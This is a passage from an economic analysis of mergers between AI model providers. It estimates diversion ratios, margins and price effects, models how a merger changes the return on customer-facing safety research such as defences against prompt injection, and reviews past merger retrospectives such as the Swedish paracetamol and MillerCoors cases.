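ln(s) − ln(s0) = α × ln(p) + σ × ln(sg) + other terms

Here s is the product's share of the whole market, sg is its share of its group, p is its price, and s0 is the share of the "outside option", meaning everything customers could do instead of using these products on OpenRouter. The other terms cover quality ratings, whether the AI model is the latest in its series, and shocks common to a given week. The nesting parameter σ ranges from 0, where the groups make no difference and the demand model is a plain logit, to 1, near which customers almost never leave their group.

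Lisk's estimate of σ is 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.87. When a product's price rises by 1%, its use falls by about 0.78% (the two numbers are similar by coincidence). Among the ten largest products, a 1% rise in the price of one increases the use of another in the same group by 0.126% on average, and the use of one in the other group by 0.008%. Substitution is about fifteen times stronger within the groups than between them.

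The estimate has several weak points. Price and popularity affect each other, so Lisk used the number and quality of competing products to isolate the effect of price. That works only if competing products affect demand solely through price and group share, which would not be true if, say, developers released more open-weight models just when users were warming to open-weight models in general. A tier's average price can also fall without any model's price changing, because customers moved to a cheaper model within the tier. Lisk partly checked for this by keeping only the weeks in which a tier's line-up stayed the same, and the results hardly changed.

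Lisk assumed that the outside option makes up half the market. The main results are similar if it makes up a third, but at two thirds, σ rises above 1 and the model no longer makes sense.

### From Lisk's estimates to a diversion ratio

Suppose that Firms A and B each hold a quarter of the closed group, and that Firm A raises all its prices by the same small percentage. In a nested logit, each firm has an effective share w, which mixes its share of the group with its share of the whole market:

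w = σ × (share of group) + (1 − σ) × (share of whole market)

Firm B's gain is proportional to wB, and Firm A's loss is proportional to 1 − wA, with the same constant in both. The diversion ratio is therefore

D = wB / (1 − wA)

The price coefficient α is part of that constant and cancels out. This helps because α is the least reliable number in the thesis. An analyst can therefore estimate roughly where departing customers go, even if the estimate of how many leave is quite wrong.

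Closed models had 78.7% of the tokens in Lisk's estimation sample. Since OpenRouter is assumed to be half the market, the closed group has 39.4% of the whole, and a quarter of that is 9.8%. The effective share of each firm is then

w = 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.098 = 0.217

and the diversion ratio is 0.217 / 0.783, or 0.28. Under plain logit, σ is zero, the effective share is just 0.098, and the ratio is 0.098 / 0.902, or 0.11. The same method gives the destination of every sale that Firm A loses:

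| Destination of Firm A's lost sales | Nested logit | Plain logit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm B | 28% | 11% |
| The other half of the closed group | 55% | 22% |
| Open-weight models | 3% | 12% |
| Outside option | 14% | 55% |

Most of the difference comes from the last row. In plain logit, more than half of the lost sales go to the outside option because Lisk assumed it was half the market. The nested version depends much less on that assumption. If the outside option is a third of the market, the ratio is 0.30, and across the confidence interval for σ it stays between 0.25 and 0.30.

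Firm B's size makes a much bigger difference. The ratio from Firm A to Firm B would be 0.44 if Firm B had 40% of the closed group instead of 25%, and 0.11 if it had 10%.

The 0.28 figure may be too low for some mergers. A customer who leaves OpenRouter and buys directly from Firm B counts as part of the outside option, even though Firm B has gained the sale. The model also still assumes that customers within the closed group spread in proportion to share. This understates how many customers two coding specialists would lose to each other, and overstates the number for a coding specialist and a provider of cheap translation. An authority could use 0.28 as a starting point for two large general-purpose providers, but it would want the parties' own data before relying on it.

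### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

Merging providers of closed models will argue that competition from open-weight models limits what they can charge. The argument looks strong on price alone. Demirer and colleagues compared models with similar benchmark scores and found that open-weight ones cost 87% to 90% less. A customer willing to switch could cut its bill to about an eighth.

Yet most customers don't switch. Demirer and colleagues describe the open-weight share of tokens as consistently below 30%, but their own usage series rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falls back to 25% in December. The share is also 25% in Lisk's sample, which runs to February 2026. If customers regarded the two kinds of model as close substitutes, a price gap this large could hardly last. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in ability,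 or that customers worry about privacy and support or trust better-known brands.

Lisk's figures lead to the same conclusion more directly. Only about 3% of the sales that Firm A loses would go to open-weight models, so on this evidence those models would do little to stop a merged provider from raising prices slightly. The result applies to small changes from the prices at the time. Open-weight models might well stop a merged provider from doubling its prices, but nobody has good evidence on where the limit is.

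The rise in the open-weight share to 45% is the best counterargument. It came as developers released more capable open-weight models, which suggests that customers do switch between closed and open-weight models when quality improves enough. The later fall is harder to interpret. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to popular closed models from xAI, above all Grok Code Fast 1. But if that model mostly added new usage, as their launch data suggest, the open-weight share could have fallen without many users leaving open-weight models.

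If two open-weight developers merged, they could not raise the price of a model that a dozen hosts already sell, because neither controls that price. But the merged company could keep its next model closed. Customers would then lose the competition between hosts as well as the competition between the two developers.

Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of −1.11, using day-to-day changes among hosts that sell the same open-weight model at different prices. By this estimate, a host that raises its price by 1% loses about 1.1% of its tokens on that model. The figure does not measure how customers move between developers.

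The figure is surprisingly small. The hosts run identical models, so a small price difference might be expected to move most of the traffic, although the hosts differ in speed and reliability. Part of the response may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses the host for customers who don't choose one themselves. If customers are this slow to switch to a cheaper copy of the same model, short-run data probably understate how much they respond to prices over a year.

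### Outages and withdrawals as experiments

When a product suddenly disappears, researchers can observe its customers' second choices without needing a price change. If a technical fault removed the product, they can also rule out demand as the cause.

The most detailed example comes from social media. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut off Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp worldwide for about six hours. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet 2026), a dissertation with a chapter on the outage co-written with Dominik Rehse, uses minute-by-minute records from the devices of about 14,000 people in the United States and Spain. It compares each person's activity during the outage with their normal activity at that time of day and on that day of the week. It then divides the extra minutes spent on each other service by the minutes lost on Meta's services, which gives a diversion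 ratio measured in time.

The ratios were low. For each minute less they spent on Meta, Americans spent an extra 0.07 minutes on other social media and 0.06 on other messaging services. In Spain the figures were 0.11 and 0.12. People spent much of the lost time off their devices. In the United States, total device use fell by more than Meta use did, perhaps because notifications from Meta's apps prompt people to pick up their phones.

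Substitution varied widely between users. For each minute lost in the outage, Americans who had used another social media service in the previous four weeks moved 0.078 minutes to such services, compared with 0.005 for those who had not. Americans used the other major services less than usual in the first three hours of the outage and turned to them only in the next three. Some of the change lasted, as Meta's share of device time over the next four weeks fell by 2.6 percentage points more among its heaviest American users than among its lightest, and the gap was still widening at the end of that period.

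An outage cuts off every customer, including the most loyal, whereas a small price rise drives away only those who were already close to leaving. The merger formula depends on the second choices of customers who were close to leaving. If they already use several products and loyal customers do not, estimates based on an outage will understate diversion to competitors.

For AI models the method is simple enough in principle. If Firm A normally serves 1,000 lots an hour, and Firm B serves 200 more than usual in an hour when Firm A is down, the ratio for that hour is 0.2. An authority could calculate this from the two firms' server logs. Several features of the market would distort the answer:

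- OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model in advance, so some traffic moves automatically. This is informative about second choices, but the developer may have chosen the fallback for reliability and would not pay for it every day.
- Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If its own servers fail, a customer may be able to get the same model from one of them, and Anthropic keeps the sale.
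- Much AI work can wait. A company that sorts documents overnight may simply run the job the next night.
- Competitors may not have enough spare processors to take a sudden rush of customers.

A longer interruption would help with the third problem, and there was one in 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Access began to return on 1 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic’s AI Models*). The withdrawal lasted nearly three weeks and was unrelated to prices or demand, which makes it a promising natural experiment, but there appears to be no study of where the usage went.

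Such a study would probably mainly measure diversion from new Claude models to old ones, while a merger analysis needs diversion from Anthropic to another company. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos. Few customers can have built much on either, and most could presumably go back to the Claude models they had used a few days earlier. Some customers may also have left because they feared another government order, a reason that would not apply to a price rise.

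### What providers earn on a sale

The other half of the calculation is the margin. A provider's overall profit or loss is a poor guide to it.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026; 金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026, a Chinese financial site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting another $2.6 billion in staff pay in shares. But much of this spending goes to fixed costs such as training and research, so OpenAI may still earn a healthy margin on each sale.

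Anthropic's figures separate the two kinds of cost better. *Anthropic单季营收115亿美元利润转正，毛利率超70%靠什么实现？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 新浪网, reports that the company's gross margin on inference (running trained models for customers) rose from 38% to more than 70% by the second quarter of 2026. Revenue in that quarter exceeded $11.5 billion, and adjusted operating profit was about $559 million. If the 70% margin applied to all revenue, about $8 billion remained after inference costs, of which training, staff and other costs used up roughly $7.5 billion.

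Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, gave a higher margin of 85% in October 2026. Palazzolo highlighted this figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Whether 70% or 85% is better for a merger analysis depends on which costs each figure includes.

With a diversion ratio of 0.28, GUPPI is 11% at a margin of 38%, 20% at 70% and 24% at 85%. The choice of margin can therefore change GUPPI more than the whole range of diversion ratios consistent with Lisk's estimates. A merger of AI providers would also have looked much less worrying when margins were 38%, even if customers were just as likely to switch between the two firms.

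An authority could not take a gross margin straight from the accounts, because gross margin is an average and the formula uses the cost of one more sale. When processors are idle at night, an extra million tokens costs little more than the electricity. When they are all busy, serving one customer means turning away another or taking processors from research, so the cost is the value of whatever the provider gives up.

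Free users also complicate the average, because a company reports a higher gross margin if it books the cost of serving them as marketing rather than as a cost of sales. When a cloud company resells a provider's model, it presumably keeps part of the price, so the provider's margin on a sale through Amazon may differ from its margin on a direct sale. The authority would therefore need to know which channel the diverted customers would come through.

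In Lisk's data, the median price of a model was 95 cents per million tokens (input and output combined), and prices ranged from 2.5 cents to $45. Firms A and B charge $10, so they resemble sellers of expensive models. For a cheaper model with the same margin, the percentages would be the same, but the dollar amounts would be smaller.

### Why current prices look too low

Lisk's own-price elasticity of −0.78 cannot describe a firm that is maximising its current profit. When the elasticity is between 0 and −1, a higher price brings in more revenue from fewer sales, so such a firm would keep raising its price until customers became more sensitive. Suppose Firm A sells 1,000 lots at $10 each, with a serving cost of $4 per lot. At an elasticity of −0.78, raising the price by 10% loses it about 78 lots. It then earns $7 on each of 922 lots, or $6,454, compared with $6,000 before. Even with no serving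 cost it would gain, because revenue rises from $10,000 to $10,142.

The general condition for maximum profit by a single-product firm is

margin as a share of price = 1 / elasticity (ignoring the minus sign)

An elasticity of −0.78 would require a margin of 128%, which is possible only if the cost of serving a customer is negative. The 60% margin of Firms A and B corresponds to an elasticity of −1.67.

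Lisk's preferred explanation is that providers deliberately charge less than they could. A low price attracts users, brings in usage data and encourages developers to build on a model before they settle on a competitor's. There is some support for this elsewhere. xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1 to the point of giving it away in some coding tools. (OpenAI's losses are weaker support than they seem, since they come partly from research and training.)

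Alternatively, the estimate may be wrong. When Lisk assumes that the outside option is a third of the market instead of half, the elasticity becomes −1.10, and at 60% it becomes −1.21. Both values are compatible with profit maximisation, at margins of 91% and 83%. Nobody can observe the true size of the outside option, so researchers cannot tell from the data which side of −1 the elasticity is on.

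Weekly data also capture only the customers who react within a week, but a provider that sets one price for the life of a model cares about those who would leave over several months. About 35% of the paying ChatGPT users questioned by Awan and colleagues said they would leave after a 25% price rise, which implies a stronger reaction, with an elasticity of roughly −1.4. People often say they will cancel and then don't, so this estimate is probably an upper limit on the immediate response.

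Both explanations are probably partly right. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so if even they respond weakly to prices, measurement error probably doesn't explain everything.

A merger authority therefore can't work out margins from elasticities, as economists often do when they lack cost data, and has to get the costs from the firms. Growth pricing would also change how the merger does harm. When Firm A cuts its price to build its customer base, some of the customers it wins would otherwise have gone to Firm B. These account for about 28% of the extra sales, on Lisk's figures. A merged company gains much less from winning those customers, because it would have had them anyway. It therefore has less reason to keep prices low and may stop discounting sooner than the two firms would have done separately.

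### Where a price rise would show up

A merger might have no visible effect on list prices a year later, because the prices of closed models rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found that 0.9% of closed models, weighted by use, changed price in a given week. That is about one change every two years, longer than most models stay popular. For open-weight models, the figure was 10.5%, or about one change every ten weeks.

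Customers of closed models get better value mainly when a provider releases a stronger model at the old price. For instance, Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A merged provider could therefore charge more for the next model, or keep the old price and release the model later.

Such a change would be very hard to detect. In the example of Firms A and B, linear demand implied a price rise of about 13%. If the price of a given level of ability would otherwise halve every year, a 13% rise would mean that customers get each price cut about two months later. Some prices have fallen much faster. The price of the cheapest model at the level of the original GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, and at that rate the delay would be 13 days.

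An investigator could read the merging firms' internal plans for future models from before the deal and check whether the merged company later charged more, or released models later, than the firms had intended. This would be more informative than comparing the merged company's prices with those of other providers, adjusted for ability, because the other providers would probably raise their prices too, which would make the merger's effect look smaller than it was.

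A provider could charge subscribers 13% more per unit of use by keeping the monthly fee the same and cutting the allowance by about 11%. Providers rarely have to explain such a cut, since they also adjust limits when processors are scarce. Users do notice tight limits. Of the 170 people who told Awan and colleagues what frustrated them about AI assistants, 15 complained mainly about limits. But users can't easily tell whether a provider tightened its limits because processors were scarce or because it faced too little competition.

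## How the same merger changes the return on safety investment

A provider that makes its model safer can win customers from its rivals. After a merger, some of those customers come from the company's own second model, so the same safety work earns less. If customers respond to better safety much as they respond to a lower price, a merger of Firms A and B would cut the return on safety work by 30% if prices stayed the same, and by 15% after prices rose. The return can also rise, mainly when safety attracts people who weren't using the other merging firm's model or when one research programme can protect both models.

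All of this concerns customer-facing safety, and it holds only as far as buyers can tell which model is safer.

### One safety project before and after the merger

Suppose Firm A can spend $1 million to defend its model against prompt injection. The better defence would increase its sales over the next year by 200,000 lots of a million tokens, or about 2.3%. Firm A earns $6 on each lot, so the project brings in $1.2 million and the firm goes ahead.

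Now suppose that 60,000 of those lots come from Firm B. This makes no difference to an independent Firm A, but a merged company would have earned $6 on each of those 60,000 anyway, so it counts only the other 140,000. They are worth $840,000, which is less than the project costs.

The safety diversion ratio is the fraction of the gained sales that come from the merger partner, here 60,000 / 200,000 = 0.3. (Economists who study new and improved products in general call it the innovation diversion ratio.) Write S for this ratio, and G for the sales that Firm A gains from one more dollar of safety spending. An independent Firm A keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar of margin:

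G × (pA − cA) = 1

The merged company also subtracts the margin that Firm B's model loses, so it stops where

G × (pA − cA) − S × G × (pB − cB) = 1

If the two firms' margins are equal, the merger multiplies the left side by (1 − S), so the return on each dollar of safety spending falls by the safety diversion ratio, S. If the margins differ, the return falls by S times Firm B's margin divided by Firm A's. If Firm B's margin were $9 per lot, the return on Firm A's safety work would fall by 45% instead of 30%.

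The safety budget can fall by a larger percentage than the return does, depending on how quickly the best projects run out. If every doubling of the budget adds the same number of sales, a 15% lower return cuts the budget by 15%. If extra sales grow with the square root of the budget, the same drop in return cuts it by 28%.

### When prices rise as well

The merger also raises prices, which makes each customer more valuable. Under linear demand, the price rises from $10 to $11.29 and the margin from $6 to about $7.29, an increase of 21%. If the better defence still brings in 140,000 lots after subtracting Firm B's losses, they are worth $1.02 million, just enough to justify the project.

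When the two diversion ratios are equal, the return after the merger, as a fraction of the return before it, is

(1 − D) × [1 + D / (2(1 − D))] = 1 − D/2

With D at 0.3, the return falls by a net 15%. A $1 million project that would have earned an independent Firm A $1.1 million is worth $935,000 to the merged company, which would drop it. To be worth funding after the merger, the project would need to have earned an independent Firm A about $1.18 million.

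The 15% also follows from the fall in sales. The stronger defence is worth just under 14 cents per lot to customers, so Firm A could add that much to its price without losing any of them. This makes the project worth that amount times the number of lots Firm A sells. The merger raises prices and reduces each model's sales by 15%, so it reduces the value of the project by 15% too. This argument assumes that every customer values the stronger defence at the same amount per token, but it holds without linear demand.

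This argument also assumes that safety spending is a fixed cost, as it is for a research team. A filter that reads every request instead adds to the cost of each token. Suppose a filter costs 10 cents per lot of tokens to run and customers value it at 14 cents. Once the provider has adjusted its price, it earns 4 cents per lot from the filter, whether it sells 1,000 lots an hour or 850. The merger therefore reduces the filter's total profit but gives the company no reason to switch it off. On this reasoning, a merger endangers research budgets more than filters.

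### When cost savings protect prices but not safety

Firms A and B could keep their prices at $10 after merging if the cost of serving a million tokens fell from $4 to $1.43. The margin would then be $8.57, and the 140,000 lots would be worth $1.2 million, the same as the project was worth before the merger.

Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili (2024), in *Mergers and Demand-Enhancing Innovation*, prove the general result for a merger whose cost savings are just large enough to keep prices unchanged at a given level of investment. Such a merger lowers the return on improving a product if the innovation diversion ratio is higher than the ordinary, price-based diversion ratio, and raises it if lower. The result still holds when other firms remain in the market.

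The table shows what the $1 million project is worth to the merged company at different safety diversion ratios. The ordinary diversion ratio stays at 0.3 throughout, and better safety adds the same number of sales at any price. Before the merger the project was worth $1.2 million in every case.

| Safety diversion ratio | Prices and costs unchanged | Price rises to $11.29 | Cost saving keeps price at $10 |
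|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.08 million | $1.31 million | $1.54 million |
| 0.2 | $0.96 million | $1.17 million | $1.37 million |
| 0.3 | $0.84 million | $1.02 million | $1.20 million |
| 0.4 | $0.72 million | $0.87 million | $1.03 million |
| 0.5 | $0.60 million | $0.73 million | $0.86 million |

When prices rise and there is no cost saving, the merger increases the return on safety only if the safety diversion ratio is below D / (2 − D), which is about 0.18 here. With the large cost saving, the limit is 0.3.

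The case in the bottom right corner of the table should worry a competition authority. Half the customers attracted by safety in that case come from the merger partner. The merger does not change prices, but the merged company drops a safety project that Firm A would have funded on its own. An authority that checked only prices would probably have approved the deal.

### Which customers a provider is trying to keep

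So far we have assumed that every customer values safety equally. In practice, a hospital cares much more about data protection than a hobbyist does, and a provider that charges everyone the same price has the most reason to please the customers most likely to leave. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced a market failure to this, because prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to inframarginal customers, meaning those who would buy anyway. Quality can be too low or too high, depending on whether the customers most likely to leave value it less or more than the rest.

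A merger can change which customers are likely to switch providers. Suppose Firm A sells 600 lots an hour to hospitals, which value better data protection at 20 cents a lot, and 400 lots to hobbyists, who don't value it at all. The hospitals trust only Firms A and B, while the hobbyists will move to anything cheaper. Before the two firms merge, better data protection wins hospitals from Firm B. Afterwards, the hospitals have no other provider they trust and the hobbyists still don't care, so the improvement wins no sales. The merged company can charge the hospitals for it only by raising the price for everyone, which would drive hobbyists away. It therefore has almost no reason to provide better data protection, even though customers value it at an average of 12 cents a lot.

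Negotiated contracts reduce this problem because a provider can charge each customer for what that customer values. In the earlier bank example, the merger raised the price from $6 to $9. If Firm A adds a safety feature worth $1 to the bank, the price becomes $7 without the merger and $10 with it. Firm A earns an extra $1 either way, so the merger doesn't change its incentive to add the feature.

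This assumes Firm A knows exactly how much the bank values each offer, which is optimistic. Still, it suggests that the weaker incentive matters most for features aimed at subscribers and small developers, who pay posted prices.

### What other models of mergers and investment add

The idea that investment falls along with sales comes from work on cost-cutting. *The Effect of Horizontal Mergers, When Firms Compete in Prices and Investments* (Motta and Tarantino, 2018) models firms that choose their prices and how much to spend on cutting costs at the same time. A firm that saves 10 cents a unit gains in proportion to the number of units it sells. A merger raises prices and reduces the merging firms' sales, so they invest less.

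Quality is more complicated because a merger has two opposing effects on the incentive to improve it. A better product takes customers from the merger partner, but the higher margin makes each new customer worth more. Motta and Tarantino show that the cost-cutting result also holds for quality in two families of demand. In one, customers care about the price minus the value of the quality, as in the 14-cent calculation for safety. In the other, they care about the price divided by quality. Outside these families, they can't say in general which effect is stronger.

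In their model, the merged firm's rivals sell more when it raises its prices, which gives them more reason to invest. In one numerical example with three firms, linear demand and investment that lowers costs, two firms merge and each cuts its investment by about 22%. The third raises its own by 12%, and total investment falls by 10%. If safety spending behaves similarly, a merger between two AI model providers would shift some safety work to their competitors, but not enough to make up the loss.

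Motta and Tarantino also consider a merger with efficiency gains just large enough to keep investment unchanged. Customers still lose because prices go up. A merged provider could therefore keep its promise to maintain its safety budget and still leave its customers worse off.

Safety research often fails, but the models above assume that a given amount of spending buys a given improvement. Federico, Langus and Valletti (2018), in *Horizontal Mergers and Product Innovation*, instead treat the outcome of research as uncertain. In their simulations, of the same two forces, the loss from taking the partner's customers is larger than the gain from coordinating prices. The merged firm therefore has less incentive to innovate, unless the merger brings cost savings or research that spills over between firms. They solved the model numerically, so the result holds for the cases they tried but is not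 proven in general.

Bourreau and colleagues, who allow for almost any demand curve, show the exceptions most clearly. They separate the effect of selling less after the merger, which usually reduces investment, from the effect of customers moving between the merging firms, which can raise or reduce it depending on which diversion ratio is larger. They find that a merger lowers investment in several standard models, but that in some cases it raises investment even without efficiencies.

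One such case is innovation that makes the two products less alike. Suppose Firm A's safety team concentrates on hospital records and Firm B's on coding agents. As each model becomes more specialised, the two compete less for the same customers, and a company that owns both can charge more for each. In the version that Bourreau and colleagues analyse, a merger raises investment when

α − c > 2τ / δ

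Here α is what customers would pay for the basic product, c is its unit cost, τ is how much innovation improves quality, and δ is how much innovation sets the products apart. The condition is easier to meet when the market is valuable and innovation mostly differentiates the products.

Even when a merger increases innovation, customers probably don't benefit. Bourreau and colleagues simulated two kinds of demand under which innovation can rise after a merger, and consumers lost in every simulation. Their explanation is that investment rises only when margins rise a lot, which requires a sharp price increase.

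*Unilateral Competitive Effects of Mergers* (Willig, 2011) extends upward pricing pressure to quality by treating an improvement as a reduction in the effective price. If every customer values the improvement equally, the quality gain needed to offset the merger's higher prices is worth the same in dollars as the cost saving that would offset them. For Firms A and B, that is $2.57 per lot on both models. The prompt-injection project was worth 14 cents, so it would take about 19 such projects, all made possible by the merger.

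### One research programme for two models

Merging firms will reply that they can do safety research once and apply it at both companies. Attacks that fooled Firm A's model are a good starting point for testing Firm B's, and the same engineers can protect both companies' data.

Suppose the $1 million project protects both models equally well. Each model gains 200,000 lots from its own improvement and loses 60,000 to the other's, so together they gain 280,000. At the higher margin of $7.29, that is worth $2.04 million, compared with the $1.2 million Firm A would have earned alone. The merged company would fund the $1 million project even if it were worth only $590,000 to either firm separately. Partial sharing would also help, since a merger that made safety research 15% cheaper would cancel the 15% fall in its return.

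But if both firms would have paid for the project anyway, total spending falls from $2 million to $1 million. Customers are no worse protected if the one programme succeeds, but they lose the second attempt. If each programme has an even chance of finding a defence that works, two independent programmes give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, while a single programme gives 50%. A weakness that the single team misses will probably be in both models.

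The merged company might keep both teams. A second programme is useful to it only if the first one fails, so its value is $2.04 million times the chance of failure. With an even chance that is $1.02 million, barely enough to cover its cost. If the first programme has an 80% chance of success, the second is worth only $408,000 and the company cuts it. Duplicate teams are therefore safest when the research is a long shot. (This assumes that the teams' chances are independent and that one team's defence works on both models.)

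Economists disagree about how mergers affect parallel research in general. Bourreau and colleagues cite models by Letina and by Gilbert in which a merger reduces the variety of projects. They also cite a model by Denicolò and Polo in which the merged firm innovates more because it concentrates its spending in one laboratory.

An authority would also ask whether the firms could share research without merging. Motta and Tarantino compare a merger with a research joint venture, in which firms decide on research together but set prices separately. In their model, where investment cuts costs, the venture never raises prices or reduces investment compared with full independence, and it leaves consumers better off than any merger that would harm them.

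This applies only partly to safety, because a safer model from Firm A takes customers from Firm B even if Firm A keeps its price the same, while cheaper processors do so only if Firm A cuts its price. Two providers that set their safety budgets jointly would want to limit how many customers they take from each other this way, just as a merged company would. It would be better for them to share results but set their budgets separately, although each might then wait for the other to pay.

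Some research spreads without any agreement, because providers publish it or staff change jobs. Before a merger, this weakens the incentive to invest, since a rival gets part of the benefit. After the merger, the combined firm counts that benefit as its own gain. In the example, if about 13% of each improvement in Firm A's model reaches Firm B's, the merger leaves the return on safety research unchanged. If 30% does, the return rises by 21%. Merging firms could make a fairly strong argument that the merger raises the return on defences they would otherwise publish, but the argument is much weaker for methods they keep secret. The combined firm still does not gain from benefits that reach other providers.

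### Why safety diversion can differ from price diversion

The customers who leave a provider over price may be quite different from those who join it for safety. A developer facing a higher bill may try a cheaper model or use fewer tokens. A hospital looking for better data protection may consider only two or three providers it already trusts. If Firms A and B are both on that short list, the safety diversion ratio could be well above 0.3. Price data would then understate the merger's danger to safety.

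The safety diversion ratio could also be lower, since better safety may attract firms that have avoided AI until now. Suppose half of the sales Firm A gains from better safety come from such firms, and 30% of the other half would otherwise have gone to Firm B. The ratio is then 0.15, and after the price rise the $1 million project is worth $1.24 million, slightly more than before the merger.

The diversion ratio can also differ between safety features. Customers who care about prompt injection may be choosing between two coding agents, while those who care about data retention may be choosing between two cloud platforms. Bourreau and colleagues write that innovation diversion is harder to estimate than price diversion, partly because innovation has many dimensions. For an AI merger, an authority would probably have to focus on the two or three features that the firms' sales documents mention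 most.

### Measuring the safety diversion ratio

No one appears to have published an estimate of safety diversion between AI model providers, but a survey could produce one. Researchers would show business buyers several models with stated prices and safety records and ask which they would choose. They would then improve Firm A's stated record, for instance by halving the share of prompt-injection attacks that succeed, and ask again. If 30 buyers switched to Firm A, 12 of them from Firm B, the safety diversion ratio would be 0.4. Repeating the survey with a price cut instead of the safety improvement would give a comparable ratio for price.

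Samples would have to be large. With only 30 switchers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.4 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6, which is too wide to show whether safety diversion was higher or lower than price diversion. Researchers would need about 350 switchers in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.4 and 0.3. They should also weight answers by spending, since a bank that moves its whole workload matters more than a hobbyist. Buyers may exaggerate how much they care about safety when an interviewer has just described it to them.

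A real incident avoids that last problem. Suppose journalists report that attackers used Firm A's agent to steal customer files. The next week, Firm A sells 5,000 fewer lots than expected from its earlier trend and Firm B sells 2,000 more, so the estimate is again 0.4. This estimate comes from a fall in safety, but for small changes, the customers who leave when a model becomes less safe should mostly be the ones who would return if it improved.

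However, a bad incident may frighten customers away from AI altogether, including from Firm B. The estimate would then be too low for judging an improvement at Firm A that doesn't affect trust in other models. Large customers can also take months to replace a model they have built into their software, though some may move part of their work sooner if they already use both providers. An investigator would therefore want to follow sales for several months and check whether either firm released a new model or changed its usage limits during that time.

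Win-loss records can provide some of the missing data, since large buyers often send providers a security questionnaire before signing. If Firm B won 40% of the contracts that Firm A lost because of its questionnaire answers, but only 25% of those that Firm A lost on price, the merger would be a bigger threat to safety than one would estimate from the price data.

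## What past mergers did to prices, quality and safety

Studies of completed mergers support the theory about prices fairly well. Prices usually rose after close competitors merged, and in two well-known cases they rose by more than standard models predicted. The evidence on quality is more mixed. After hospital takeovers, American patients reported slightly worse care, while German heart-attack patients became more likely to survive. In England, competition between hospitals was associated with worse heart-attack care in the 1990s and better care after 2006. Much of this variation depends on whether prices are fixed, whether customers can see quality, and who pays when something goes wrong.

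### Predicted and actual price rises

A Swedish merger offers an unusually good test because economists predicted its effect on prices beforehand. In 2009 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought AstraZeneca Tika, its only competitor in paracetamol, which made up 42% of Swedish painkiller sales. A simulation for the competition authority predicted that paracetamol prices would rise by 34% if the merger brought no cost savings. The authority allowed the deal anyway, partly because Sweden was about to end its state pharmacy monopoly and new sellers seemed likely to enter.

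Björnerstedt and Verboven had run the simulation. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2013) compares prices in the two years before the merger with prices in the two years after. Paracetamol prices rose by 42%, most of it within a month, while aspirin prices rose by 11% and ibuprofen prices barely changed. Relative to aspirin and ibuprofen together, paracetamol prices rose by 35%, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. Few new sellers entered the market, and they came late.

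Buyers may not have noticed the price rise because the medicines regulator had required smaller packs. One of the best-selling products went from 30 tablets for 41.50 kronor to 20 tablets for 38.50, so the price per pack fell while the price per tablet rose by 39%. A tighter usage limit on a chatbot plan can hide a price rise in the same way.

The simulation did worse on individual firms. Its basic version assumed that each company set prices independently. A second version assumed that companies already partly coordinated, giving their rivals' profits 75% as much weight as their own.

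| Company | Predicted, independent pricing | Predicted, partial coordination | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca Tika (merging) | 21% | 20% | 43% |
| GSK (merging) | 60% | 45% | 46% |
| McNeil | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Bayer | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Meda | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Nycomed | 1% | 4% | 1% |

McNeil, the largest rival, raised its prices by much more than either version predicted. Customers therefore had less reason to switch away from paracetamol, and its market share fell by about 3 percentage points instead of the predicted 7. In the published version of the study, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016) consider higher costs and partial collusion as possible explanations.

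The assumed shape of demand mattered as much as it does for Firms A and B. The 34% prediction assumed that customers stay about equally sensitive to price as prices rise. When Björnerstedt and Verboven let customers become more sensitive, the prediction fell to 13%, far below the actual increase. The companies' cost data gave good reason to prefer the first assumption even before the merger, because it implied margins of 49%, broadly in line with the data, while the second implied 16%. Lisk's main demand estimate for AI models would fail this check because it implies a margin above 100%.

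### When rivals follow

In 2008 the brewers Miller and Coors combined their American businesses in a joint venture, MillerCoors. The US Justice Department approved it without conditions. In UPP terms, the cost saving was large because each company could brew its beer in the other's plants and save on shipping. Diversion was low because both competed mainly with the market leader, Anheuser-Busch, rather than with each other.

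Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, used supermarket sales records to track beer prices before and after Miller and Coors merged. Inflation-adjusted prices had been falling for at least seven years. Just after the merger, the prices of Miller Lite and Coors Light rose by about 8%. Anheuser-Busch, which was not part of the deal, raised the price of Bud Light by nearly as much. The prices of Corona and Heineken, the imported beers used for comparison, roughly followed their earlier trends.

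Unilateral effects can't easily explain why Anheuser-Busch, which wasn't part of the merger, raised its price as much as the merging firms did. Miller and Weinberg estimate that prices were 6% to 8% higher than they would have been if the brewers had kept setting them independently. In their preferred model, MillerCoors and Anheuser-Busch each behave as if they received about 26% of the other's profits. The main alternative explanation is that Anheuser-Busch's costs happened to rise at the same time. In *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, a summary of their work, they calculate that those costs would have had to jump by about 12% and stay there, which they find implausible.

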